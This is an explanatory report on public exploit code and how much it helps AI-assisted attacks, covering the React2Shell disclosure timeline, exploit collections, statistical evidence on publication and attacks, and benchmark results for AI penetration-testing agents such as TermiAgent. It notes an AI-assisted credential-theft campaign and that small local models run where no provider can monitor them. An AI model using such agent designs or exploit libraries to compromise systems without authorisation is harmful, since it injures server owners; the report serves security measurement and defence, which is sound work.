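# Public exploit code and what it adds to AI-assisted attacks

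## What is exploit code, and why do people publish it?

Exploit code, or an exploit, is software, or sometimes only a carefully built piece of input, that uses a flaw in a program, called a vulnerability, to do something the program should forbid, such as reading another user's files or taking over the machine. Researchers post many exploits on the open web, usually after the program's maker has released a fix. They do this so that other people can test their own systems, write rules that detect attacks and check that the fix works, but attackers download the same files.

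People were publishing exploit code decades before current AI, but language models have reduced the skill needed to use it. A model with access to a computer can find a published exploit, adapt it and try it on a target with little human help. The model might also have broken in without the published exploit, and much of the dispute over publication is about how often it would have. One well-documented flaw illustrates most of the terms needed to follow the dispute.

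### One vulnerability, from discovery to the last unpatched server

React is a free software library that a large share of websites use to build their pages. In November 2025 the security researcher Lachlan Davidson found that anyone on the internet could run their own code on many React servers, without a password, by sending a specially made request. The flaw soon became known as React2Shell.

Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such reports. According to the timeline from React (2025), Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was testing it with hosting companies, some of which set up temporary protections for their customers. On 3 December the team released the fix and announced the vulnerability, but held back the technical details to give users time to update.

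*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives standard names for the roles people play in disclosing a flaw. Here, Davidson was both finder and reporter, the React team was the vendor, and everyone who runs a React server is a deployer. Sometimes there is also a coordinator, a go-between such as CERT/CC itself, who can help when one flaw affects many vendors' products.

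The announcement carried the number CVE-2025-55182. CVE is the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, each with a number and a short description. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and defenders' tools rely on them to identify programs that need an update. Many tools failed to flag Next.js, a popular framework built on React, because it includes its own copy of React. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, says this is why Next.js briefly had a second number, which the catalogue's managers later rejected as a duplicate.

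Until 3 December, React2Shell was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the maker has not yet released a fix. It then became an n-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed and fixed but is still exploitable on every system without the update. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system.

Within hours people were posting supposed proofs of concept (PoCs), meaning code that shows a vulnerability is real, but the first ones were bogus. They worked only on servers whose developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors, which is unsafe even without React2Shell. JFrog, a software security company, found no genuine PoC among those on the code-hosting site GitHub in its early analysis, *CVE-2025-55182 and CVE-2025-66478 (“React2Shell”)*. Davidson worried that defenders would try a fake, watch it fail and conclude that they were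 safe.

A real proof of concept (PoC), from a researcher who goes by maple3142, began to circulate about 30 hours after the announcement. The security company Rapid7 tested it and confirmed on 4 December that it worked, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Davidson released the original PoCs several hours later, explaining in a statement quoted by Cyble that public ones were already circulating. By 5 December, Metasploit, a widely used exploit collection, included a version that was a ready-to-run exploit, meaning one that works against a real target with little or no change by the user.

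On the same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added React2Shell to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. By 8 December, Rapid7's honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers do, had logged attempts to install remote-control software using the technique from the 4 December PoC. Some attackers had not needed the PoC. Cyble reports that groups linked to China were exploiting the flaw within hours of the announcement, before any working public code is known to have existed.

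Deployers then had to install the fix, and many were slow to do so. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for exposed machines, found more than 165,000 vulnerable addresses on 8 December, a count that Sophos cites. In April 2026 Cisco Talos described an automated campaign that had used React2Shell to compromise at least 766 machines. On 30 November 2026, almost a year after the fix, CloudSEK's *React2Keys* described an AI-assisted operation that had stolen more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other credentials from over 19,000 victims. According to the summary in ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026), the intruder also planted an access key that keeps working after the owner installs the fix, so updating alone will not secure those servers.

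### Kinds of exploit code

News reports often say that "a PoC exists" for some vulnerability. That can mean several quite different things.

The mildest kind is a checking script, which tests whether a system has the vulnerability without breaking in. Many scripts just read a version number. Metasploit's documentation lists grades of certainty for people who write checks: "Detected" means that the program is present but its state is unclear, "Appears" means that indirect evidence, such as the version, suggests the flaw is there, and "Vulnerable" is only for checks that have triggered the bug and returned hard evidence, such as the contents of a file. A check at that top grade is close to an exploit. Checks can also be wrong. Davidson praised the early React2Shell scanners but warned that some hosting companies had protected their customers inside the running server, so a scanner could flag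 a machine on which the attack would fail.

A crash-only PoC crashes the program and does nothing else. For flaws in how a program handles memory, a crash is often the first thing a researcher can show, and it may be all a vendor needs to see. Turning the crash into control of the machine can take far more work, partly because operating systems have defences against it, such as randomising the memory locations an attacker would need to know.

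A full exploit lets an attacker benefit from a vulnerability, but it may work only on a machine set up like its author's. In *Autosploit*, Moscovich, Bitton and colleagues (2020) ran exploits against many configurations of a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine to find which settings determined whether they worked. One exploit they describe, for an old flaw in the file-sharing program Samba, fails if the victim's machine lacks a particular scripting language, even though the flaw is still there.

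A module is an exploit that somebody has rewritten to fit a collection's common format, with settings for the target, documentation and often a check for whether the target is vulnerable. The attack is the same, but most of the work is already done, so the user does not have to understand the flaw or even read the code.

### The main collections

Metasploit is an open-source framework, developed by Rapid7, for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. It includes exploits, auxiliary modules for tasks such as scanning, and post-exploitation modules for use once the tester is inside. It keeps the exploit, which gains access, separate from the payload, which then runs on the victim's machine, so that users can combine them. Moscovich and colleagues put its size at about 2,000 exploits in 2020, and Rapid7 now advertises 4,000 in its *Vulnerability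 & Exploit Database*. Metasploit is intended for professional testers, but criminals also use it.

Unlike Metasploit, which is a tool, Exploit-DB is an archive. OffSec, a security training company, opened it in November 2009 as a rebuilt version of an older archive called milw0rm. OffSec's *About The Exploit Database* describes it as a free public service for penetration testers and vulnerability researchers, made up of exploits and PoCs that people submit or that staff gather from mailing lists and other public sources. When possible, the archive also keeps a copy of the vulnerable program so that readers can try the exploit on the same software its author used. Entries stay largely as their authors wrote them, and some need much more work than others.

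GitHub is a general code-hosting site that doesn't require people to show that an exploit works before uploading it, so new PoCs often appear there first, as do fakes. ThreatRoundup counts hundreds of repositories for React2Shell alone. CyberScoop's *React2Shell fallout spreads to sensitive targets as public exploits hit all-time high* reported that the flaw had more verified public exploits than any other CVE. Researchers, students, defenders in a hurry and attackers all search the site, and they all have to sort the real exploits from the fakes.

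Scanner templates are short text files that specify what a scanning program should send to a server and which reply indicates a particular vulnerability. Nuclei, an open-source scanner, has a large shared library of them. A company's security team can run a new template across thousands of its own servers in an afternoon, and an attacker can run the same template across other people's servers. Most templates only check for signs of a vulnerability, but some confirm it by triggering it. Those templates have to contain working attack input, which a knowledgeable reader can reuse.

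Vulhub, an open-source collection of ready-made vulnerable systems for researchers and educators, provides targets for exploit code. Each system comes with documentation of the flaw and the steps to exploit it. A student can start one on a laptop, practise attacking it and then delete it, without touching anyone's real server. Researchers also use Vulhub to measure what AI can do in this field. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, built its benchmark partly from Vulhub's systems.

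### Why disclosure arose

In the 1980s and early 1990s, vendors often ignored flaws that researchers reported privately, which left the flaws open for anyone else to find. Largely in response, some researchers began publishing the details, exploit included, whether or not a fix existed. This became known as full disclosure, and the best-known place for it was Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. These researchers reasoned that vendors would find a crowd of worried customers much harder to ignore than a private letter, and that customers who knew about a flaw could at least switch off the affected service. The drawback is that attackers get the details on the same day, before anyone has a fix to install.

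Most of the industry has since adopted a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor first and keeps the vulnerability secret for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the vendor prepares a fix. The vulnerability and the fix are then made public together. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the process as gathering information from finders, coordinating how the affected parties share it, and then informing the public. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988. The vendor still has a reason to hurry, because the finder can publish when the embargo ends.

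In July 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and counterpart agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued joint guidance on receiving reports from researchers. According to TechInformed's summary, reports that arrive through ordinary customer-support channels may still be overlooked or accidentally disclosed.

On 26 November 2026, somebody published a PoC for a flaw in Cacti, a network-monitoring program, before there was a patch. Attack attempts began the next day, and Cacti's maintainers released a patch on the 29th. ThreatRoundup's *Cacti’s Guest-to-Shell Bug Is Now Under Attack, and Patched* (2026) reports 1,841 attempts from 111 addresses by the 30th, none of them a confirmed takeover of a working server. Cacti's users had no patch for about three days after the PoC came out, whereas React's users had one roughly 30 hours before the first working public exploit.

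Those 30 hours also show that coordination gives people much less control over when exploit code becomes public than over when the vulnerability does. The React team withheld the details, but React's code is open, so anyone could compare the old and new versions and work out what the fix had changed.

### Agents, containers and uplift

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It might scan a server, read the output, then choose and carry out the next step, all without a person directing each move. Shen and colleagues split a penetration test among several agents, which gathered information about the target, looked for vulnerabilities and tried to exploit them. The agents could also search online for attack techniques, and the results of such searches include public exploits. Their paper cites a Rapid7 figure that human testers take about 80 hours on average for one job,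 so automation has an obvious appeal.

A container packages a program with everything it needs, such as libraries and settings, so that it runs the same way on different machines. Docker is the best-known system for making containers. Vulhub's targets are containers, and an exploit can go in one too. Moscovich and colleagues put the vulnerable program in one container and Metasploit in another, then used Metasploit to attack the program. Much public exploit code depends on particular versions of other software, which a container can include.

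Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a resource than the same attacker would achieve without it. For public exploit code it is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{compromise with the public code}) - P(\text{compromise without it})$$

The attacker, the model, the budget of time and money, and the target have to be the same in both terms. If the agent with the code also gets twice as many attempts, the difference includes the effect of the extra attempts as well as the code. The second term removes only the exploit code. The CVE entry, the vendor's announcement and the fix stay public, and a capable attacker can learn a lot from them.

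To measure how much published exploits help an AI agent, we need its success rate both with and without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes over 80 of 100 test servers when it has the exploits. If it takes over 75 without them, the uplift is 5 percentage points; if it takes over only 10, the uplift is 70 points. CloudSEK could count some 19,000 victims of React2Keys, but nobody can count how many there would have been if no one had published a React2Shell exploit.

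Uplift also depends on the attacker. The PoC of 4 December probably added little for the groups that were attacking React servers within hours, but a novice with no idea how the flaw worked may have been unable to attack without it. Uplift can be negative, as when an agent uses up its budget on one of the fake PoCs. The second term is harder to measure for AI, because a model trained on an exploit may still reproduce parts of it after the experimenter has taken the file away. The measured difference can then be smaller than the true effect of publication.

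## Does publishing exploit code lead to more attacks?

Attackers exploit vulnerabilities that have public exploit code several times as often as those that have none. Publication probably accounts for some of that gap, but researchers choose which flaws to write exploits for, and they often choose ones that attackers would want anyway. Most of the evidence comes from security companies, which compare the dates of attacks their sensors detect with the dates exploit code appeared. Those records are fairly good evidence that public code spreads attacks to more victims, but much weaker evidence on whether attackers would have left a flaw alone without it.

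### The older studies

The main older measurements come from Kenna Security, which sold software for ranking vulnerabilities by risk, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that analysed Kenna's data. The first volume in their series, *Prioritization to Prediction*, covered CVEs up to the end of 2017. About 23% of them had exploit code, and attacks had been observed on 2%. Attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if code existed, and detected attacks increased fivefold when the code was released.

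Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covers almost 60,000 CVEs from 2017 to 2020. Of these, 6.5% had known public exploit code, 3.7% had recorded attacks, and 1.3% had both. That means 20% of the CVEs with public code had recorded attacks (1.3 out of 6.5), compared with about 2.6% of the rest (2.4 out of 93.5), nearly an eightfold difference. But about two thirds of the CVEs with recorded attacks had no known public code.

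The difference in attack volume was larger. Among exploited flaws, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Attackers can exploit some simple flaws without any code, which might obscure the difference, so the analysts repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run programs remotely. For those flaws, the ratio of attack activity rose to nearly 30.

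The analysts also compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose code came out afterwards. Measured from the date of the patch, attacks happened 98 days earlier on average when the code came first. (The previous volume had put the shift at 47 days, over a shorter follow-up.) Kenna Security tested three possible explanations:

- Early code might push organisations to patch sooner. They actually patched more slowly, taking 63 days on average, against 53 when the patch came first.
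- Early code might help defenders notice attacks that were already happening, because security companies can use the code to write detection rules. In that case, detections should leap on the day a rule goes live. Less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity fell on that day, and rules tended to arrive later when code preceded the patch.
- Early code might help attackers start sooner. The analysts could not reject this one.

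Kenna overstated its case when it said it had ruled out every other explanation for the shift. When an exploit is public before the patch, attackers may already have been using the flaw, or the vendor may have been slow to fix it. Either could lead to early attacks even without the published code. The 98-day result also doesn't cover code released after a patch, which is the normal practice under coordinated disclosure.

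*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (2020), by Householder and colleagues at CERT/CC, found that about 4% of CVEs had public exploit code within a year. They searched two public exploit repositories. Wider searches find more code, which is one reason published estimates of this share vary so much.

Defenders already use exploit code as a warning sign. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days, and published exploit code is one of its inputs. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, recommends a threat score of 75 out of 100 for a flaw with a PoC and 100 for one that relevant attackers are already exploiting. This is sensible whether or not the code causes attacks, because code can help predict attacks just by appearing for the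 same flaws that attackers target.

### What the 2026 figures count

The most widely repeated recent number comes from CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' machines. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that, among vulnerabilities with a public PoC, 88% of the exploitation it observed from January to June 2026 took place within 48 hours of the PoC's release. This calculation includes only attacks, so it leaves out PoCs that nobody used.

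Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers publish PoCs for 1,000 vulnerabilities. Attackers exploit 50 of them, 44 within 48 hours. Two quite different percentages follow:

$$P(\text{attack within 48 hours} \mid \text{PoC and an attack}) = \frac{44}{50} = 88\%$$

$$P(\text{attack within 48 hours} \mid \text{PoC}) = \frac{44}{1000} = 4.4\%$$

If researchers then publish another 1,000 PoCs that attackers ignore, the 4.4% falls to 2.2% but the 88% doesn't change. The 88% is the figure a defender needs to decide how fast to react to a PoC that attackers will use. Somebody deciding whether to publish needs something closer to the 4.4%, along with how many of those 44 attacks would have happened anyway.

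The example counts vulnerabilities, but CrowdStrike's phrase "observed exploitation" could refer to separate attacks. If it does, one flaw attacked thousands of times on its first day could outweigh dozens of flaws that attackers were slow to exploit.

In November 2026 CrowdStrike published a higher figure, 91%, but press accounts differ on what it is a percentage of. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) describes it as a share of observed exploited vulnerabilities with public PoCs, which matches the August wording. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes it as a share of all vulnerabilities with public PoCs.

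Lagonsin's version can't be right. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 4,015 vulnerabilities disclosed from January to June 2026 that have exploits, and 91% of those would be more than 3,600. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, counts only 495 CVEs with first evidence of exploitation in the same six months, and many of those were years old. Even if all 495 had been new flaws with public code, they would make up about 12% of Flashpoint's total.

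Figures for 2025 show a similar pattern. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 of that year's CVEs, while VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 CVEs, of any age, with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had therefore begun exploiting at most about 8% of the 2025 CVEs with exploit code by the end of that year. Many of the 10,480 had only AI-generated PoCs that did not work, so the share would be higher among CVEs with working exploits.

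The press has misreported other CrowdStrike figures too. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) repeats the 88% figure but omits the condition that a PoC was public. CrowdStrike's own press release wrongly states that 42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure, whereas its *2026 Global Threat Report Wrapped* (2026) reports that such exploitation increased by 42%.

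In the fastest case in CrowdStrike's November research, the attack came 35 minutes after the PoC. Attacks that fast are not new. Cloudways' *Cloudflare Reports Rapid Exploitation of Vulnerabilities Following Disclosure* (2024) describes one that Cloudflare saw 22 minutes after a PoC, and CrowdStrike says the pattern predates frontier AI models.

VulnCheck's report shows much slower exploitation. Of the 495 CVEs, 116 (23%) had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, and another 75 (15%) had it within the following month. The other 304 (61%) took longer, and 55 of them were more than four years old. The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Roughly 200 CVEs reached the list within 31 days of publication, about as many as in VulnCheck's comparison figures for 2024 and 2025, even though the number of new CVEs had grown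 sharply.

Two more sets of figures fall in between. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses data from an open-source security tool that reports attacks on its users' servers. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) summarises Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026.

| Source | Finding | Cases counted | Clock starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
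| CrowdStrike | 88% within 48 hours | Exploitation it observed of flaws with a public PoC | PoC release |
| Pogorelec, on Rapid7 | 71% within a week | Exploitation in Rapid7's data | Disclosure |
| CrowdSec | 36% within a day, 85% within 30 days | 332 exploited CVEs, late 2024 to mid-2026 | CVE publication |
| VulnCheck | Median of 80 days | 495 CVEs with first evidence of exploitation in early 2026 | CVE publication |
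| Czarniak, on Mandiant | Mean of minus 7 days | Exploited flaws | Patch |

These can all be correct, because a five-year-old flaw with a new PoC can count as a two-day case for CrowdStrike and a five-year case for VulnCheck. CrowdSec sends out a detection rule when a new CVE gets a temporary protection, so its servers are well placed to catch the first attempts, and its sample probably leans towards flaws that attackers quickly tried to exploit.

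Even a day or two's difference in the starting date can change whether an attack appears to follow the release of exploit code. In its August press release, CrowdStrike dates the fast attacks by Chinese groups from PoC release in one place and from disclosure in another. The attacks were on React2Shell, whose first working public PoC appeared about 30 hours after disclosure, so an attack within 24 hours of disclosure came before that PoC.

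Mandiant's figure of minus seven days in the table is easy to misread because it is a mean, and a few very early attacks can pull a mean below zero. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, although nine of the ten attacks followed the patch. The mean alone therefore can't support Czarniak's reading that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists. It also doesn't measure anything about the publication of exploit code. Attackers who struck before the patch mostly had no published exploit to copy, except where someone had released one early.

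### Attractive flaws draw both sides

A flaw in a widely used program that anyone on the internet can reach attracts researchers and attackers for the same reasons. The flaw's attractiveness is therefore a confounder. It raises both the chance that someone publishes exploit code and the chance of attacks, so the two go together even if neither causes the other.

Confounding alone could in principle produce Kenna's eightfold difference. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 flaws, 1,000 are attractive to attackers and 9,000 are dull. Researchers publish exploits for 600 of the attractive flaws and 400 of the dull ones. Attackers never look at the published code. They exploit 30% of the attractive flaws and 1% of the dull ones, whether or not an exploit is public.

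| | Attractive, exploited | Dull, exploited | Total exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flaws with public code | 180 of 600 | 4 of 400 | 184 (18.4%) |
| 9,000 flaws without | 120 of 400 | 86 of 8,600 | 206 (2.3%) |

Attackers exploit flaws with public code eight times as often, and publication has caused none of it. In general, the gap that an observer sees has two parts:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{effect of publishing} + \text{gap that would exist anyway}$$

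The last term is how much the two groups of flaws would have differed in attack rate if nobody had published exploit code. In the invented example, it accounts for the entire gap of about 16 percentage points. In Kenna's data, the gap is about 17 points, and the data don't show how much of it each term accounts for.

There is good reason to think that the second part is large. In a Microsoft analysis, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) find that attacks concentrate in a small, high-impact subset of CVEs. Published exploit code similarly concentrates on flaws that get attention. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) describes VulnCheck staff reviewing dozens of new GitHub exploit repositories a day, with spikes for high-profile flaws and emerging threats.

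Kenna compared only flaws that allow remote control, which removes some of the confounding but still groups flaws in popular web servers with flaws in programs that hardly anyone runs. This especially affects the volume figures, because a few flaws account for so many of the attacks. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) followed 473 exploited CVEs from 2019. Fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks on a typical flaw in the bottom three quarters, and only about 6% of the CVEs had attacks detected by at least one organisation in a hundred. A few very attractive flaws that also had public code could therefore produce much of a fifteenfold difference in total activity.

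The link is also weak when flaws are grouped by vendor. In Volume 7, Drupal and Apple had the highest shares of flaws with published exploit code, but attackers exploited Adobe's flaws far more often than any other vendor's.

### Attacks that come first

Sometimes attacks come before the public exploit code and may even prompt it. Once an attack is reported, researchers have good reason to work out how it was done and publish a proof of concept so that others can test for the flaw. A study that records only whether a flaw has both public code and attacks would count such cases as evidence that publishing does harm.

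Attacks often start before or on the day a flaw is made public, and exploit code published later can't have caused those first attacks. According to InfoQ's *The Attacker Defender Divide* (2021), attackers had exploited about a quarter of the flaws in Kenna's sixth volume before disclosure. VulnCheck found a similar share exploited on or before the day of CVE publication: 24% in 2024, 29% in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026.

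Kenna's sixth volume found no typical order of events. The most common sequence fitted only 16% of the 473 flaws, and there were more than 100 others. Over half of the flaws already had exploit code when their CVE entries were published. The code therefore often arrived together with the patch and the public description, and any of the three could have helped an attacker.

Some attackers work without public exploit code. VulnCheck found that 56% of the 2025 CVEs that ransomware gangs exploited were first identified through zero-day attacks. About a third of the ransomware CVEs still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

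However, exploit code released after attacks on a flaw have begun can still bring in many more attackers. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in the web-hosting program cPanel by 23 February 2026 (Miller-Osborn, 2026, *Cyber Intel Brief*), and the patch came out on 28 April. *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports that the number of cPanel servers involved in malicious activity rose from 146 on 30 April to 15,448 on 1 May, after exploit details became public.

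Comparing attacks on the same flaw before and after release is more convincing than comparing different flaws. The cPanel flaw was just as attractive to attackers on 30 April as on 1 May, so attractiveness can't explain the jump in attacks. The same reasoning applies to the fivefold rise in Kenna's first volume. However, these comparisons can't easily separate the effects of events that happen close together. The cPanel patch, announcement and exploit details all came out within days of each other. The jump is therefore good evidence that public information about a flaw multiplies attacks, but weaker evidence that the exploit code did so.

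### What the sensors miss

No company sees all attacks, and different companies see different ones. VulnCheck's decoys, which are real vulnerable machines, recorded attacks on 61 of its 495 CVEs. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. For most of the other 434, VulnCheck relied on other organisations, and 79 sources were each the first to report at least one flaw.

Counts can therefore rise because more people are looking. VulnCheck links much of the increase in exploited CVEs since 2024 to WordPress security companies, which began assigning CVE numbers to plug-in flaws on a large scale. Trends also differ between the companies that publish counts. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before, while VulnCheck's count of early exploitation barely changed.

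It is also difficult to define an attack. Kenna's analysts acknowledged that many network sensors record attempts, including attempts against machines that don't have the affected program. Some of the activity isn't hostile. When a researcher released a PoC for a Linux flaw in April 2026, CrowdStrike found that about 94% of the events in the first 24 hours were related to testing with public PoC code. Counting tests like these as exploitation raises the share of activity that falls within 48 hours of a PoC.

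Public code also makes attacks easier to detect. To detect attacks on a flaw, a company needs to know what they look like, and a published exploit provides an example. Attacks on flaws without public code are more likely to go unnoticed, which would exaggerate Kenna's eightfold and fifteenfold differences. Kenna's test of the detection explanation doesn't correct for this, because it compared flaws whose code was released before a patch with flaws whose code was released after one, so both groups had public code.

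The dates are unreliable too. Aviatrix's *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog* (2026) points out that attacks often begin well before CISA adds a flaw to its list. In 2022 CISA added hundreds of flaws, including some that were more than a decade old, so the median delay for that year was 1,484 days.

PoC dates are just as unreliable. VulnCheck's reviewers accepted only about 45% of the GitHub exploit repositories they checked in 2026, down from about 51%, and Peterson says the most common reason for rejection was that the repository contained no exploit. A study that measures time from the first repository with "PoC" in its name may start too early, as it would with React2Shell.

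### What a causal estimate would need

An experiment could approximate comparing the same flaw with and without a published exploit, which nobody can do directly. Researchers with working exploits for patched flaws could toss a coin to decide whether to publish each exploit immediately or after 60 days. The two groups of flaws would be equally attractive to attackers on average, so a difference in attacks over those 60 days would be due to the earlier release.

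The experiment would have to include every flaw from the start, even those attackers never exploit, which CrowdStrike's percentages leave out. Before the coin toss, security companies would need private access to all the exploits so that they could write equally good detection rules for both groups. The researchers would also have to separate new attacks from those already under way. They would need to measure the share of vulnerable machines that were compromised, because a count of attempts would include scans and harmless tests.

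A study would need a large sample of flaws to detect whether publishing exploit code leads to more attacks. Suppose attackers exploit 5% of the flaws whose exploit code stays private, and publication doubles that to 10%. By a standard calculation, the study would need about 430 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need many more to detect a smaller effect.

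Somebody else might also publish an exploit for a flaw in the delayed group, as happened with React2Shell. The sound approach is to leave the flaw in the group that the coin chose. The experiment then measures the effect of one researcher's decision to wait. This effect will be smaller than that of keeping the code secret altogether, but researchers usually control only their own decisions.

Without an experiment, analysts could look for releases whose timing didn't depend on the attacks, such as a conference talk scheduled months ahead or a policy of publishing a set number of days after the patch. They could then compare attacks just before and just after the release with attacks on similar flaws that had no release that week. This comparison fails if the researcher chose the date because of what was already happening, as Davidson did with React2Shell.

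## How much more can an AI agent compromise when it has ready-made exploits?

In the three most relevant experiments, public exploit code raised AI agents' success rates by about 15 to 21 percentage points on average. One agent gained nothing, and another gained 38 points. The researchers knew that every target was vulnerable, so the results show how much exploit code helps against a vulnerable system, not how many systems on the internet an agent could take over.

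### TermiAgent and its exploit library

In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an agent called TermiAgent on 230 simulated servers. Each server ran one vulnerable program and up to seven harmless ones, and the vulnerabilities came from a set of 30 CVEs. TermiAgent started with only a range of network addresses, so it had to find the server, identify the vulnerable program, and break in. It succeeded if it got a shell, a command line for controlling the server, in at least one of five tries.

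TermiAgent's library held 1,378 exploits from GitHub, which the researchers' software had packaged with instructions for the agent, and another 1,077 from Metasploit. The researchers ran the main comparison on Qwen3-30B, an openly available model with 30 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) TermiAgent took 118 servers with the full library and 83 without the packaged GitHub exploits:

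$$\text{uplift} = \frac{118}{230} - \frac{83}{230} = 51.3\% - 36.1\% = 15.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Mai and colleagues also tested TermiAgent without its memory design, which picks out the notes that matter for the program under attack. The model then had to read the agent's entire record at every step, and TermiAgent compromised only 39 servers. That was 79 fewer than with the memory design, a drop more than twice as large as the one from removing the packaged exploits. The drop was largest, at nearly 20 servers, among those that ran eight programs.

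TermiAgent still had its whole exploit library in the memory test, yet with poor memory it did much worse than an agent with good memory and no packaged exploits. The researchers didn't test an agent that lacked both, so their results can't show whether an agent with poor memory gains less from exploit code. It probably does, because an exploit is little use to an agent that has lost track of what it is attacking.

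The comparison with older agents also suggests that an agent's design matters more than the packaged exploits. Using the same model, TermiAgent compromised 83 of the 230 servers without the packaged exploits, while VulnBot, an earlier agent, compromised five.

### Why the 15 points are only a rough estimate

The agent without the packaged exploits probably still had Metasploit. Mai and colleagues describe withholding only the exploits packaged from public repositories, and Metasploit covers at least some of the 30 CVEs. Five of them also appear in an older benchmark, *AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), which included real-world flaws only if Metasploit had an exploit for them. The 15 points therefore seem to measure what the packaged exploits add to Metasploit. The uplift from all public exploit code, compared with none, is probably larger.

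By contrast, the choice of CVEs makes the benefit of an exploit library look larger than it would be for CVEs in general. The researchers picked flaws in free, open-source software that they could reproduce in a laboratory and that let an attacker run code remotely. Flaws like these are unusually likely to have a working public exploit. Most CVEs have no public exploit code, so an agent facing a random sample would gain much less from a library.

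A different choice of 30 CVEs could also have produced a much larger or smaller uplift. The 230 servers average about eight per CVE, so the 35 extra servers are about as many as four or five CVEs would supply.

The number of tries matters too. If an agent has a probability $p$ of taking a server on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is:

$$P(\text{success within five tries}) = 1 - (1-p)^5$$

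If all the servers were equally hard, five-try success rates of 51.3% with the exploits and 36.1% without them would correspond to 13.4% and 8.6% on a single try, an uplift of about 5 points. If the agent instead compromised each server either on every try or never, the single-try uplift would be 15 points, the same as over five tries. The five-try figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the single-try figure to one whom defenders would block after a failed attempt.

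All the models in the test date from 2025. Newer models are better both at writing their own exploits, which could shrink the uplift from ready-made ones, and at using other people's, which could increase it.

### A small model that beat GPT-5

Mai and colleagues also ran TermiAgent, with its full library, on models of very different sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Servers taken, out of 230 |
|---|---|---|
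| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 137 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 131 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 116 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 118 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion | 128 |
| GPT-5 | Not public | 91 |

(The 8-billion-parameter model's total is doubtful, because the researchers' own breakdown by number of programs per server adds up to 111.)

The best result came from a model that can run on a laptop, where no AI company can monitor its use or cut off access. Ready-made exploits may substitute for skill, because the model only has to choose one and fill in details such as the target's address. This would explain why scores barely changed between 4 billion and 685 billion parameters. The drop at 1.7 billion suggests that a model still needs some minimum of skill.

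However, TermiAgent's memory design and the way it splits the job into small steps could also have made up for a weak model. If the exploits were responsible, removing them should hurt the 4-billion-parameter model more than the larger ones. Mai and colleagues removed them only for Qwen3-30B, so they can't tell whether the exploits were responsible.

The other explanation is that the harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its commands, suited some models badly. There is good evidence that this happened to GPT-5. On the 33 tasks of AutoPenBench, GPT-5 solved 22 with the benchmark's own simple agent but only 11 in TermiAgent. Qwen3-30B solved 3 with the simple agent and 15 in TermiAgent. GPT-5's training data may have included solutions to the benchmark, which could have inflated the 22, but it clearly performed below its ability in TermiAgent.

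GPT-5 had similar trouble in VulnBot, where it compromised three of the 230 servers, while DeepSeek-V3 compromised 15. In the logs, GPT-5 wrote commands about 40% longer than DeepSeek's, often chaining several together, and VulnBot couldn't handle them.

Safety refusals account for little of the gap. GPT-5 refused in 11 of its 1,150 tries with TermiAgent. Even if it would have compromised another server in each of those 11 tries, its total would have been only 102.

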